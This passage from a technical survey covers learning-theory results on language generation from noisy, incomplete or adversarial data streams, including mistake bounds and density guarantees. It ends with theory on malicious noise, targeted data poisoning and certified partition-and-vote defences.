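Li and Zhang also proved that a collection has the non-uniform guarantee under noise exactly when it is the union of a growing sequence of collections, C₀ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ …, each with a finite NC₁. Given such a sequence, the generator moves to later collections as examples accumulate and eventually reaches one that contains the target. Conversely, given a generator that works at noise level 1, Cⱼ can consist of the languages for which it needs at most j examples. Every countable collection has the guarantee, because Cⱼ can be the first j languages in a list of the collection, and every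 finite collection has a finite NC₁.

This answered another open question by showing that Raman and Raman's sufficient condition is equivalent to their seemingly weaker necessary one. The sufficient condition required NCᵢ to be finite at stage i, so the noise level rose along the sequence. The necessary condition allowed a different sequence for every noise level. Both are equivalent to the condition with NC₁, because if NC₁ is finite at a stage, NCᵢ is finite there for every i. Raman and Raman had conjectured that the right condition would have to go beyond both.

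### Where every further false string does harm

Generation in the limit behaves differently. For every number i, Bai and colleagues construct a collection that tolerates i false strings but not i + 1. The case i = 0 already shows the method, and uses the number 0 as a marker. The collection contains two kinds of language:

- Rising languages contain 0 and every integer from some point upwards.
- Falling languages lack 0 and contain every negative integer.

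Either kind may also contain any other integers. On clean data, the generator outputs new negative numbers until 0 appears, then ever larger positive numbers. If the target is falling, 0 never appears. If it is rising, 0 eventually appears, and the outputs then grow past the point above which every integer is valid.

A single false string makes the marker useless. The adversary first shows 0, then 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target might be "all integers from 0 up", so the generator must eventually output an unseen positive number, say 50. The adversary then shows −1 and resumes counting above every number that either side has used so far. The stream still fits a rising language that lacks 50, so the generator must again output an unseen positive number. The adversary skips that number too and shows −2. If this continues forever, the stream contains every negative integer and none of the positive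 numbers that the generator was forced to output. It is then a stream for a falling language in which 0 is the only false string, and the generator has made infinitely many mistakes.

For larger i, the markers are the i + 1 numbers from 0 to i. Rising languages contain all of them and falling languages contain none. The generator switches to positive numbers only after it has seen every marker. An adversary can forge the full set with i + 1 false strings, but not with i.

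This hierarchy is compatible with Li and Zhang's equivalence because the two results concern different collections. No collection in the hierarchy has a non-uniform guarantee even on clean data, because the adversary can withhold the markers for arbitrarily long when the target is rising. This also follows from Raman and Raman's recent-half proof, which shows that a non-uniform guarantee on clean data implies success in the limit at every finite noise level. A collection that fails at level i + 1 therefore cannot have the guarantee.

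### Knowing how many strings are false

The marker strategy depends on knowing i. Bai and colleagues constructed another collection to show how much this knowledge can matter. Each rising language consists of all integers from some non-negative starting point upwards. Each falling language contains every negative integer and any set of non-negative ones. The negative numbers serve as markers, and there are infinitely many of them. A generator given an upper bound i on the number of false strings in the stream outputs ever larger positive numbers until it has seen every number from −1 to −(i + 1), and then outputs negative numbers.

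If the noise is only guaranteed to be finite, the generator has no such threshold. If it waits for a fixed number of markers, the adversary can forge that many. If it raises the required number over time, the adversary can release the negative numbers of a falling language so slowly that their count never reaches it. Bai and colleagues prove that every other strategy also fails. At any point, every example so far may be false, because the target may be a rising language that starts above all of them.

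For uniform and non-uniform generation, knowing the noise level does not make success possible for any more collections. Li and Zhang's results imply that if success is guaranteed for a collection at noise level 1, a single generator can handle every finite level without being given the level.

### Omissions compared with insertions

Bai and colleagues proved that a generator with a uniform or non-uniform guarantee keeps that guarantee unchanged when the adversary omits infinitely many valid strings, as long as infinitely many remain. The beginning of a stream with omissions could also be the beginning of a complete stream in which the missing strings come later. A generator whose deadline does not depend on the order of the examples must therefore be correct by that deadline in both cases. This argument does not cover inserted strings, because no clean stream contains them.

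In the limit, the two kinds of corruption look more alike, because the collection with markers from 0 to i tolerates i omissions or i false strings, but not i + 1 of either. The generator needs a different rule for each, though. If strings may be missing but none are false, it should switch as soon as it sees one marker, since a single marker proves that the target is rising. If strings may be false but none are missing, it should wait until it has seen every marker.

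If an adversary can insert up to *a* false strings and omit up to *b* true ones, the generator sees at most *a* markers for a falling target and at least *i* + 1 − *b* for a rising one. It can tell the two apart by counting markers as long as *a* + *b* ≤ *i*.

A generator that tolerates omissions may still fail on noise. Mehrotra and colleagues show this with Charikar and Pabbaraju's generator, which tolerates omissions because it has a non-uniform guarantee for every countable collection. In their example, the target is the positive whole numbers. Each of the other languages contains −1, −2, the whole numbers from 1 up to some point, and all the integers from −100 downwards. The adversary inserts −2 and −1, then shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator discards the target at once because the target lacks −2. At each later step, some other language contains every example shown so far, and the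 generator outputs a number from −100 downwards, which is always wrong. The collection is countable, so a generator designed for noise would succeed on it.

The table sets out which collections each kind of corruption puts out of reach.

| Notion | First false string | Each further false string | Omissions | Does knowing the noise level help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | some collections, including countable ones | no more | none, even if infinitely many | no |
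| Non-uniform generation | some uncountable collections | no more | none, even if infinitely many | no |
| Generation in the limit | some uncountable collections | further uncountable collections | some uncountable collections, and more with each further omission | yes, for some uncountable collections |

A countable collection can therefore lose only its uniform guarantee. This limits how much the other losses matter in practice, because all the languages that a grammar, a computer program or a finite set of model parameters can describe form a countable collection. An uncountable collection necessarily contains languages with no finite description, and the adversaries in these proofs rely on such languages when they assemble a target from the generator's mistakes.

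### Generators that must name a language

Corruption causes another loss, even when the collection has only two languages. A learner is *proper* if it must answer with a member of the given collection. A proper generator succeeds if the language it names eventually lies entirely inside the target. On clean data, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves this for every countable collection, so the restriction excludes none of them.

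Mehrotra and colleagues show that one corrupted example is enough to change this. Their two languages are "all numbers but 1" and "all numbers but 2". If the stream contains every positive whole number, the corrupted example could be 1 or 2, so the target could be either language. Neither language lies inside the other, so a proper generator has no safe answer. An omission has the same effect, since the stream 3, 4, 5 and so on could be "all numbers but 1" with the 2 missing or "all numbers but 2" with the 1 missing. More examples do not help in either case, because the whole stream fits both languages with one error.

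A generator that outputs strings can still continue with numbers above 2. Mehrotra and colleagues' algorithms use this ability to output strings without naming a language on the list, because the intersections and edited languages they generate from are in general not on it.

Naming the wrong language does more practical harm after the omission than after the insertion. Suppose the target is "all numbers but 1" and the generator names "all numbers but 2". The only invalid string in the named language is 1. After the insertion, the adversary has already shown 1, so any unseen string from the named language is valid. After the omission, neither 1 nor 2 has appeared, so a generator that draws unseen strings from the named language may output 1.

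## Proofs about corruption that never stops

Every guarantee so far assumes that the data contains only finitely many false strings. A growing corpus is unlikely to meet this condition, because the people and models that introduced its early errors usually keep making more. Mehrotra and colleagues let the adversary insert false strings forever and limit only the rate at which they occur. Every countable collection still allows generation in the limit if this rate tends to zero, but some collections do not if the adversary can hold it at a constant above zero.

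### The kinds of corruption

The results separate finite contamination, with finitely many false strings and finitely many omissions, from noise that never stops. Endless noise has a vanishing rate if its rate tends to zero. It has a constant rate c if its rate eventually stays at or below c, even if it does not tend to zero. An adversary may combine either kind of endless noise with arbitrary omissions, as long as infinitely many valid strings still appear. The generator is not allowed to repeat its own outputs.

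The main theorem shows that one generator succeeds on every countable collection, even when vanishing noise and arbitrary omissions occur together. But for each constant noise rate c, however small, there is a finite collection on which every generator fails. Li and Zhang summarise the result as a condition on the fraction of noisy strings, which is more exact than the original abstract's "contaminated examples" because omissions need no limit. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that noise and omissions differ because a generator fails by producing invalid strings, not by leaving out valid ones.

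### Why the earlier methods fail

Suppose the target is the odd language from the earlier examples, which contains the odd numbers plus 2 and 4. The adversary places the false strings 6, 8, 10, 12, ... at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, ... and fills the other positions with the odd numbers in order. The stream begins 6, 8, 1, 10, 3, 5, 7, 12, and it never includes 2 or 4. The noise rate tends to zero, as in the earlier example with false strings at these positions.

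The recent-half method relies on the last false string eventually dropping out of the most recent half of the examples. Here the false strings never stop, because one appears at every position that is a power of two. The recent half contains such a position at every step, so the clean-data generator always receives at least one string that rules out the target. After 1,000 examples, for instance, the recent half runs from position 501 to position 1,000 and includes the false string at position 512.

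Adding every finite edit of every language to the collection does not help either, because unending corruption would require infinite edits, and adding all of those would make the collection uncountable. A generator that raises its assumed noise level in stages may raise it too slowly to keep up with the false strings.

A more promising method keeps every language whose observed noise rate is low, but it can never discard a language for good, because the target's rate may be high at first, as it is in this stream. No finite number of examples can establish that a rate will stay low, and a wrong language's rate may cross a fixed limit in both directions forever, so the generator would readmit that language again and again.

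### Ranking the languages by their noise rates

Mehrotra and colleagues' algorithm demotes a language, rather than discarding it, whenever its observed noise rate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1/4 for the first language on the list, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third, and so on. At step n, the algorithm considers the first n languages.

1. For each language, it computes the share of the examples so far that the language lacks, and compares this share with the threshold.
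2. It finds the step at which the language's current unbroken run within its threshold began. If the language is over its threshold now, the algorithm uses n + 1 instead. This number plus the language's position on the list is its score.
3. It sorts the languages by score, lowest first, and breaks ties in favour of the earlier position.
4. It intersects the languages from the top down for as long as the intersection stays infinite, and outputs a new string from the result.

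A language's score can only rise. The target's score eventually stops rising because its noise rate tends to zero, and so stays within the threshold from some point on. If a language keeps exceeding its threshold, its score grows without limit, and it eventually ranks below the target permanently.

Only finitely many languages remain at or above the target, because a language's score is never smaller than its position on the list. Each of these languages eventually stays within its threshold. The thresholds add up to 1/2, so at most half of the first n examples are missing from at least one of these languages, and at least half belong to all of them. This half grows without limit as n grows, so the languages share infinitely many strings. Step 4 therefore always reaches the target, and from then on every output is valid.

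For the stream above, suppose the even language is first on the list and the odd language second. The odd language first comes within its threshold of 1/8 at step 48, when 6 of the 48 examples are false. It stays within the threshold afterwards, so its score remains 48 + 2 = 50. The even language lacks most of the examples, and its score at step n is n + 2. The scores are equal at step 48 and the even language wins the tie, but from step 49 the odd language ranks first. Its intersection with the even language is only {2, 4}, so the algorithm correctly generates from the odd language alone. The missing 2 and 4 make no difference because the algorithm counts only strings that have appeared.

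Mehrotra and colleagues show that, under vanishing noise, a generator can work without the scores. It keeps the languages that are within their halving thresholds at the current step and intersects them in their original order. Languages that share only finitely many strings cannot all stay within their thresholds for long, because the halving means that half of a growing stream would have to lie in their finite intersection. Unlike the finite-edit algorithm, the versions with and without scores must both determine whether an intersection is infinite. Whether membership queries or other simpler queries could be enough is an open question.

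### Why a constant rate can be fatal

If noise were unrestricted, the adversary could alternate between strings from two disjoint languages, and half of the stream would be false whichever language was the target. With larger collections of languages, the adversary can use the same strategy at lower noise rates.

Suppose there are k languages, where language i contains every whole number except those that leave remainder i when divided by k, and the stream is 1, 2, 3, and so on. With k = 3, one language lacks the multiples of 3, another lacks 1, 4, 7, ..., and the third lacks 2, 5, 8, .... Each language lacks one third of the stream, so the stream is a valid noisy stream for all three. But every number is missing from one of the languages. For example, if the generator outputs 100, it is wrong when the target is the language that lacks 1, 4, 7, ....

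The generator produces infinitely many outputs, so at least one of the k remainder classes must contain infinitely many of them. The adversary chooses the language that lacks this class as the target, so the generator has made infinitely many mistakes. The argument works for any k, and the noise rate is about 1/k. At a permitted noise rate of 1 per cent, 101 languages are enough, since each lacks 1/101 of the stream, or about 0.99 per cent.

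The false strings in this example are systematic. If the target is the language without multiples of 101, the stream still contains every multiple of 101, as regularly as it contains each valid class. These errors are closer to a widespread misconception than to scattered mistakes, and a learner could never detect them from more data of the same kind.

Mehrotra and colleagues also give the exact condition for generation at a constant rate c with arbitrary omissions. Consider any finite group of languages from the collection that share only finitely many strings. There must be no stream on which the noise rates of all of them eventually stay at or below c. If such a stream exists, a generator that reads it has to be right for the whole group at once, and it runs out of common strings. If none exists, the ranking algorithm succeeds with the same threshold c for every language. The k languages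 above fail this test whenever c exceeds 1/k, because they share no strings and the stream 1, 2, 3 and so on keeps all their rates close to 1/k. (The main text of the paper illustrates the condition with the remainder classes themselves, but each of those lacks all but 1/k of the stream. The appendix has the version given here.)

A counting argument shows that small collections are safe. If at most a share c of the stream falls outside each of k languages, then at most kc of it falls outside one or more of them. When kc is less than 1, a positive share of the stream belongs to all k languages, so they have infinitely many strings in common. With 99 languages and a rate of 1 per cent, at least 1 per cent of the examples belong to all of them.

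The generator does not need the rate as an input in this case. It can use Raman and Raman's noisy closure and let the assumed noise level grow to about one false string for every k examples. This works because, by their bound for finite collections, each false string raises the number of examples needed by at most one per language.

The paper's introduction gives the safe size as "at most 1/c" languages, which would include 100 languages at 1 per cent. The theorem in its appendix requires strictly fewer than 1/c, and a small change to the example confirms that 100 is too many. The changed example adds the numbers from 1 to 100 to each of the 100 languages. On the stream 1, 2, 3 and so on, no language's noise rate ever exceeds 1 per cent, yet the languages share only those 100 numbers.

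Some infinite collections also tolerate a constant rate of false examples, including the arithmetic progressions from the earlier sections. If every two progressions in a finite group have a number in common, the whole group has infinitely many in common. A group that shares only finitely many numbers must therefore contain two progressions with no number in common, and every example is missing from at least one of those two. So for one of them, there must be infinitely many points in the sequence at which it lacks at least half of the examples so far. The condition therefore holds for every rate below 50 per cent, and a generator can tolerate false examples at any such rate.

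The condition's failure rules out only generators that stop making mistakes altogether. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), among other work, counts mistakes instead.

### How much of the target the outputs cover

The ranking algorithm may intersect many languages, so its outputs may be a tiny part of the target. Density measures the fraction of the target that the outputs cover. If a generator outputs 4, 8, 12 and so on, its outputs have density 1/4 when the target is all the whole numbers and 1/2 when the target is the even numbers.

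In general, one lists the target's strings in a fixed order and computes the share of the first N that the outputs include. This share may never settle as N grows. Suppose the outputs are all the numbers with one digit, three digits, five digits and so on. They cover 91 per cent of the numbers up to 999 but only 9 per cent of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values. The *upper density* is the highest value the share keeps returning close to, here 10/11, and the *lower density* is the lowest, here 1/11. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei introduced these measures to the theory in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025).

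Density can be measured in two ways. *Element-based* density counts all the strings the generator outputs over the whole game. *Set-based* density measures what it could produce at a single step if someone stopped the game there and kept asking for more, as users do with a trained model. A generator has high set-based upper density if it reaches a broad range of outputs again and again, and high set-based lower density only if it keeps that range at every step from some point on.

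On clean data, Kleinberg and Wei achieved an element-based upper density of 1/2 and lower density of 1/8 for every countable collection. No generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the target, because the adversary can show about half of the strings before the generator produces them. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) later raised the lower density to 1/2. It also proved that a generator can achieve half the lower density of the strings the adversary reveals. For example, if those strings have lower density 0.4 in the target, the outputs can have lower density 0.2.

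Finite contamination leaves the element-based guarantees unchanged. Mehrotra and colleagues again run the clean-data generator on the collection of finitely edited languages, which works because finitely many edits do not change a language's density. They obtained densities of 1/2 and 1/8 this way, and the same argument preserves the improved lower density of 1/2. Set-based upper density also keeps its clean-data value of 1.

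With finite contamination, set-based lower density can be impossible to guarantee even for a collection of two languages, such as the primes and all the whole numbers. On clean data, some infinite collections rule it out, but no finite collection does. In the two-language example, the adversary first shows whole numbers in order until the generator settles on a broad range of them. It then shows only primes. The non-primes shown so far could be finite noise, so the generator must eventually restrict itself to primes. The adversary then returns to the numbers it skipped, and the cycle repeats.

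If this continues forever, the stream contains every whole number, and none of them is false if the target is all the whole numbers. But the generator has limited its output to primes infinitely often, and the primes have density zero, making up 25 of the first 100 whole numbers but only 78,498 of the first million. If the even numbers replace the primes, the best possible set-based lower density is 1/2.

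The attack works only if the generator is not given the noise level. If it were given a limit of five false strings, it could permanently rule out the primes after seeing a sixth number that is not prime.

Under vanishing noise, the adversary needs no cycles. It shows the primes in order, except at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it shows the next number that is not prime. This stream eventually contains every whole number, so it is both a clean stream for the whole numbers and a stream for the primes with a vanishing noise rate. A generator that succeeds for both targets must eventually output only primes, so if the target is all the whole numbers, its output has density zero under every version of density, upper or lower.

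The loss occurs even if the data contain no errors. A generator that must allow for a vanishing share of false strings cannot distinguish them from valid strings of a rare kind, so it has to leave out the rare kind.

Some collections allow higher density. For set-based density under vanishing noise, Mehrotra and colleagues prove that the achievable density depends on how much the languages overlap. Whenever a finite group of languages shares infinitely many strings, the shared part must have at least the desired lower density in each of them. For example, three languages that each lack a different remainder class modulo 3 allow a density of 1/2, because any two of them share one class, which is half of each. All three share nothing, so the condition does not apply to them as a group.

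The abstract of Mehrotra and colleagues' 2026 conference version states that dense generation is possible for all countable collections exactly when the contamination is finite. The claim holds for element-based density and set-based upper density, but set-based lower density cannot be achieved for some countable collections, even with clean data.

### An adversary who cannot show hard examples early

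The prime-number attack requires the adversary to show large numbers while skipping most of the smaller ones. The millionth prime is 15,485,863, so after about a million examples the adversary has shown primes above 15 million but left out nearly all the other numbers below them. Mehrotra and colleagues ask what changes if the rules prevent this.

Each language's strings have a fixed order, which one can think of as running from easy to hard. An adversary is *M-bounded* if, from some point on, the nth example is either false or among the first M × n strings of the target. With M = 10, once the rule applies, the thousandth example must be either false or among the first 10,000 strings. This also limits omissions, because an adversary who skips too many strings soon runs out of strings in the permitted range. If the target is all the whole numbers, the prime-number stream eventually breaks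 the rule for any fixed M, because the nth prime grows faster than any fixed multiple of n.

Against such an adversary, a generator can again achieve positive density for every countable collection, even with vanishing noise and any omissions the rule still permits. The set-based lower density can be as close to 1/M as desired. To see why, suppose M is 10 and some part of the target contains 990 of the first 1,000 examples. These 990 all lie among the first 10,000 strings of the target, so this part covers at least 9.9 per cent of those strings. If the same holds at every later step, the part's lower density is at least 0.099.

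The algorithm is the ranking algorithm with two changes. It also demotes a language when the examples run too far ahead in that language's order, and it stops intersecting before the result becomes too sparse in any of the languages involved. It must be given M and be able to compute densities.

No generator can guarantee more than 1/M. The adversary can show mostly multiples of M, with the other whole numbers at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The nth multiple of M is M × n, which is just within the rule. The generator has to stay with the multiples of M in case they are the target. For element-based density, the algorithm achieves nearly 1/(2M), and it is not known whether any generator can do better.

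The table compares the guarantees that hold for every countable collection.

| Corruption | Are outputs eventually all valid? | Element-based lower density | Set-based lower density |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 1/2 | none, because of some infinite collections |
| Finite contamination | yes | 1/2 | none, because of some pairs of languages |
| Vanishing noise, arbitrary omissions | yes | none, because of some pairs of languages | none, because of some pairs of languages |
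| The same, with an M-bounded adversary | yes | nearly 1/(2M) | nearly 1/M |
| Constant noise rate | no, because of some finite collections | none | none |

### Whether this explains curriculum learning

*Curriculum learning* means training a model on easier examples before harder ones. In the 2025 version of their paper, Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that it "may be crucial" for learning from web data with high contamination rates. The suggestion is not in the abstract of the 2026 version.

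The theorem gives it limited support, because it requires a noise rate that tends to zero, whereas errors on the web may well make up a steady share of the text. At a constant rate, good order does not help. Every generator for the remainder-class languages fails on the stream 1, 2, 3, ..., which is already in perfect order. When the noise rate tends to zero, a generator can produce valid strings from data in any order, and the order matters only for coverage.

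An M-bounded stream also doesn't have to look much like a curriculum. For example, the stream 1, 3, 2, 7, 6, 5, 4, 15, 14, ... satisfies the rule with M = 2, even though each block of numbers starts with the hardest. The rule excludes only streams that keep getting further ahead.

The theorem compares a curriculum with the worst possible order, but the usual alternative to a curriculum is a random order. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that random sampling is a different restriction, because a distribution that gives enough weight to distant strings can make them appear early. It is an open question whether their density results hold for random samples.

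Evidence from real training is mixed, and it concerns training stability rather than coverage or tolerance of false text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic curricula for Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Training went through the same phases in every order. Two indicators of instability were higher with random order in the smaller models, but the gaps were narrower in larger ones. Sorting the text by difficulty also changed when the models saw each source, so difficulty alone may not explain the differences in stability.

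## Proofs that allow some mistakes or some error

Generation in the limit requires a generator to eventually stop making mistakes, so one that makes a mistake in every million outputs, forever, fails just as one that is always wrong does. Counting the mistakes, or bounding their share of the outputs, distinguishes the two. It also gives useful guarantees at constant noise rates, where for some collections no generator can be guaranteed to eventually stop making mistakes. Research on prediction, where a learner labels examples instead of producing new ones, has bounded error in this way since the 1980s, and has also led to defences with a guarantee against a stated number of poisoned examples.

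### Counting mistakes

A generator can make its last mistake late and still make few mistakes. Butoi and Cotterell's pair of languages share exactly 184,755 strings, and an adversary who shows all of them first can force a mistake at the next step. But a generator that outputs shared strings while any have not yet been shown makes only that one mistake, because the next new example reveals which language is the target.

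*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* extends this idea to every finite collection. Each language starts with a weight of 1. At each step, the generator outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. After the adversary shows the next example, the generator updates the weights:

- If a language lacks the example, its weight falls to 0.
- If a language contains the example but lacks the generator's output, its weight doubles.
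- All other weights stay the same.

The total weight never rises. The generator chose the output for which the languages containing it have the most total weight, so the languages that lack the output weigh no more than those that lack the example. The doubling therefore adds no more weight than the first rule removes. On clean data, every mistake doubles the target's weight, which cannot exceed the total. With 1,024 languages, this can happen at most ten times. For N languages, the bound is log₂ N mistakes, and some collections force that many.

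For an infinite list of languages, a suitable generator's mistakes grow at most logarithmically with the target's position. It makes at most 60 mistakes if the target is the millionth language, but the last may come very late. For some lists, any generator that makes its last mistake about as early as Charikar and Pabbaraju's method guarantees must make at least i − 1 mistakes on the language at position i.

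With noisy data, a weight of 0 would discard the target after one false string, so the noisy version only reduces the weight. Suppose that M of the examples so far are false. For any chosen value of γ above 0 and up to 3/4, there is a generator that makes at most this many mistakes:

(1 + 2γ)M + (log₂ N)/γ

When γ is small, each false string adds close to one mistake to the bound, but the term that depends on the number of languages is larger. With 1,024 languages and 250 false strings, the bound is 520 mistakes for γ = 1/2 and 400 for γ = 1/10. For the same case, Raman and Raman's bound guarantees no mistakes after 256,001 + d distinct examples, where d is the size of the largest finite intersection. It is an open question whether a single generator can achieve both bounds.

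The new bound holds at every step, even if the noise never stops. It covers the earlier example of 101 languages that each lack one remainder class, where about 9,900 of the first million examples are false. With γ = 1/10, the generator makes fewer than 12,000 mistakes in a million outputs, or about 1.2 per cent.

No generator can do much better, because the adversary can again choose the language that lacks the generator's most frequent remainder class, which accounts for at least 9,901 of a million outputs. The rate of mistakes can therefore stay close to the noise rate of 0.99 per cent but cannot fall below it.

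If the noise rate tends to zero, the count implies only that the rate of mistakes also tends to zero, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues' ranking algorithm eventually stops making mistakes.

### Comparing the outputs with the data

All of these results assume that one language in the collection is the target. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, drop this assumption, since real examples may not fit any candidate language. They call this setting *agnostic*. For each language h in the collection, they compare the generator's outputs with the examples it received. The *regret* after T steps is

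(outputs outside h) − (examples outside h).

If 340 of the first 1,000 outputs and 300 of the first 1,000 examples lie outside h, the regret for h is 40. The generator meets the *no-regret* standard if its largest possible regret over all languages and all streams, divided by T, approaches zero as T grows.

The bounds depend on the collection's *Littlestone dimension* d, a measure from the theory of prediction. Suppose a learner predicts whether each string in a sequence belongs to an unknown language from the collection, and is told the right answer after each prediction. The dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make. For a finite collection of N languages, it is at most log₂ N.

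If all the examples belong to one language in the collection, the number of mistakes is O(d log(1 + T/d)). For arbitrary examples, the regret is O(√(dT log(1 + T/d))). Here O means "up to a constant factor", and logarithms are to base 2. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the expressions inside the O are about 100 and 1,000.

The paper also gives formulas with explicit constants for a generator that knows T in advance. These give 121 mistakes on clean data and a regret of about 2,200 on arbitrary data, so the share of outputs outside any given language can exceed the share of examples outside it by up to 22 percentage points. After a million examples, this margin falls to 2.7 points.

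If there is a target and 30 per cent of the examples are false, a no-regret generator can produce 30 per cent invalid outputs forever. For the 101 remainder-class languages, an error rate equal to the noise rate is unavoidable. But for a collection of 99 languages with 1 per cent noise, Mehrotra and colleagues' algorithm eventually makes no mistakes, while the no-regret standard still permits an error rate of 1 per cent.

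In other cases the no-regret standard is harder to meet. For example, the collection of all languages that lack only finitely many strings is countable, so generation in the limit is possible. But for every T, the target may lack all of the generator's first T outputs, so the worst case is T mistakes in T steps, as Li and colleagues prove.

The opposite can happen with an uncountable collection. Suppose we divide the strings into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more strings, and each language leaves out at most one string from each block. A generator that works through new, ever larger blocks makes at most one mistake per block, so its mistakes become rarer, but they may never end because every new block can contain another missing string.

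A guarantee for clean data may also imply little about arbitrary data. Li and colleagues construct a countable collection of languages for which a generator can make at most two mistakes on clean data, because two valid examples identify infinitely many safe outputs. On arbitrary data, the regret for this collection is at least T/3, because the adversary can produce a stream for which some language contains many of the examples but none of the outputs.

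### Random samples and the meaning of "valid"

The adversary in these games chooses every example. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) instead draw the examples independently from a fixed source. An output is valid if it is new and has a probability above zero under that source.

Without further assumptions, this task is impossible because for every generator there is a source on which its output is almost always invalid at infinitely many sample sizes. The task becomes possible if the collection is finite and the source can produce every string of at least one language in it. The probability of an invalid output then falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The generator can choose a safe language by checking whether all of a language's early strings appear in the sample. They soon do if the source can produce the whole language,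 but otherwise at least one of them never appears.

This definition treats recurring errors as valid. Suppose the correct outputs are the even numbers, and the source produces every even number with some probability but an odd number 10 per cent of the time. If every odd number is possible, every new number is a valid output. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's guarantee is therefore about imitating the source and does not protect against its errors.

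### Predicting labels from corrupted examples

In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error is below some chosen ε. Leslie Valiant added *malicious noise* to this model in 1985. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary chooses both the example and its label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class of rules, learning is possible only if η is below ε/(1 + ε), however much data or computing power the learner has.

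The proof uses two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. In a simplified version, a spam filter has to learn whether newsletters, which make up 10 per cent of honest mail, are spam. One candidate rule treats them as spam and the other does not, but the rules agree on everything else. Suppose newsletters are in fact spam. Of 1,100 training messages, 1,000 are honest, including 100 newsletters labelled "spam". The adversary supplies the other 100, all newsletters labelled "not spam".

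If the other rule were correct, the adversary could produce the same mixture by reversing its labels. In both cases, the learner sees 100 newsletters with each label, and more data would not break the tie. Whichever rule it chooses may be wrong on 10 per cent of honest mail. The corrupted share is 100 in 1,100, or 1/11, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 10 per cent.

Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. If each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes. In the spam example, most newsletters would still have the right label.

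A filter that tosses a coin for each newsletter would be wrong on only 5 per cent of honest mail, whichever rule is correct. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that a learner can always halve the deterministic error in this way with a reasonable amount of data. Earlier work had reduced it only to 6/7 of its value without needing an enormous sample. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, leaving out an amount that shrinks with more data.

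| What the adversary can do | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a random share η of the examples ("malicious") | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) |
| Replace any share η of its choice ("nasty") | 2η | 1.5η |
| Change only the labels, on any share η of its choice | 2η | η |

An adversary who can choose which examples to replace does more damage, because each replacement also removes a correct example. If 100 of 1,000 honest messages are newsletters, relabelling 50 of them leaves as many newsletters with the wrong label as with the right one. Corrupting 5 per cent of the data can therefore cause an error of 10 per cent.

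Kearns and Li also studied learners that see only positive examples, as a generator does. In one example, there are eleven rules and eleven special cases, and each rule accepts all the special cases but one. The adversary keeps showing the case that the correct rule rejects, until all eleven cases look equally acceptable. The learner can guarantee an error below 10 per cent with a probability of at least 10/11 only if less than 1 per cent of the examples are corrupted. The remainder-class languages have the same structure, but a classifier has to decide about each special case, while a generator can avoid them all if the languages share infinitely many other strings.

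### Attacks on a single prediction

A rule with an average error of 1 per cent can still fail on exactly the cases an attacker cares about. In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker sees the training data and the test case before changing up to a share η of the training examples. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody proved in 2021 that if η tends to zero as the data grows, every class of rules learnable on clean data remains learnable under such attacks.

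For a fixed η, the error that poisoning causes depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Hanneke and colleagues, in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), proved that the best achievable error is of order dη if some rule fits the clean data perfectly. To see where the factor d comes from, suppose there are ten rare kinds of message, each making up 0.1 per cent of the data. An attacker who can change 0.1 per cent of the examples can erase the evidence about any one kind. An attacker who has to act before knowing the test case can affect only the kind they chose. If the attacker knows the test case, all ten kinds are vulnerable, and together they make up 1 per cent of messages.

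The extra error is larger if no rule fits perfectly. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that it is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For the same d and η, √(dη) is 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for dη.

The learner must also use randomness to achieve this guarantee. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. Changing about 100 of the training tosses is usually enough to reverse the majority, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the prediction wrong nearly every time, instead of half the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. The learner of Chornomaz and colleagues chooses among the rules at random and favours those that fit the data well, so a few changed examples only slightly alter its chances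 of choosing each rule. A version of this learner has the same guarantee even if the attacker can see its random choices in advance.

### Splitting the data and voting

These theorems bound the error over all possible data. A *certified defence* instead guarantees that a particular prediction by a particular trained system will not change if up to a stated number of training examples are poisoned. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such guarantees in three steps.

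1. A fixed function of each example's content assigns the example to one of k parts of the training data.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

An inserted example goes into one part and can affect only one model. It cannot move other examples to different parts, because each example's assignment depends only on its own content. In the worst case, it changes one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two.

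Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. After 199 insertions, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, so the answer doesn't change. After 200, it may be 500 to 500, and the tie-breaking rule decides the outcome. The prediction therefore withstands 199 or 200 inserted examples, whatever they contain. Deleting an example has the same effect as inserting one. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion because the new version may belong to a different part, so the certificate covers about 100 alterations.

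The certificate also covers backdoors, where the attacker adds a trigger to the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not change the prediction without poisoned training data.

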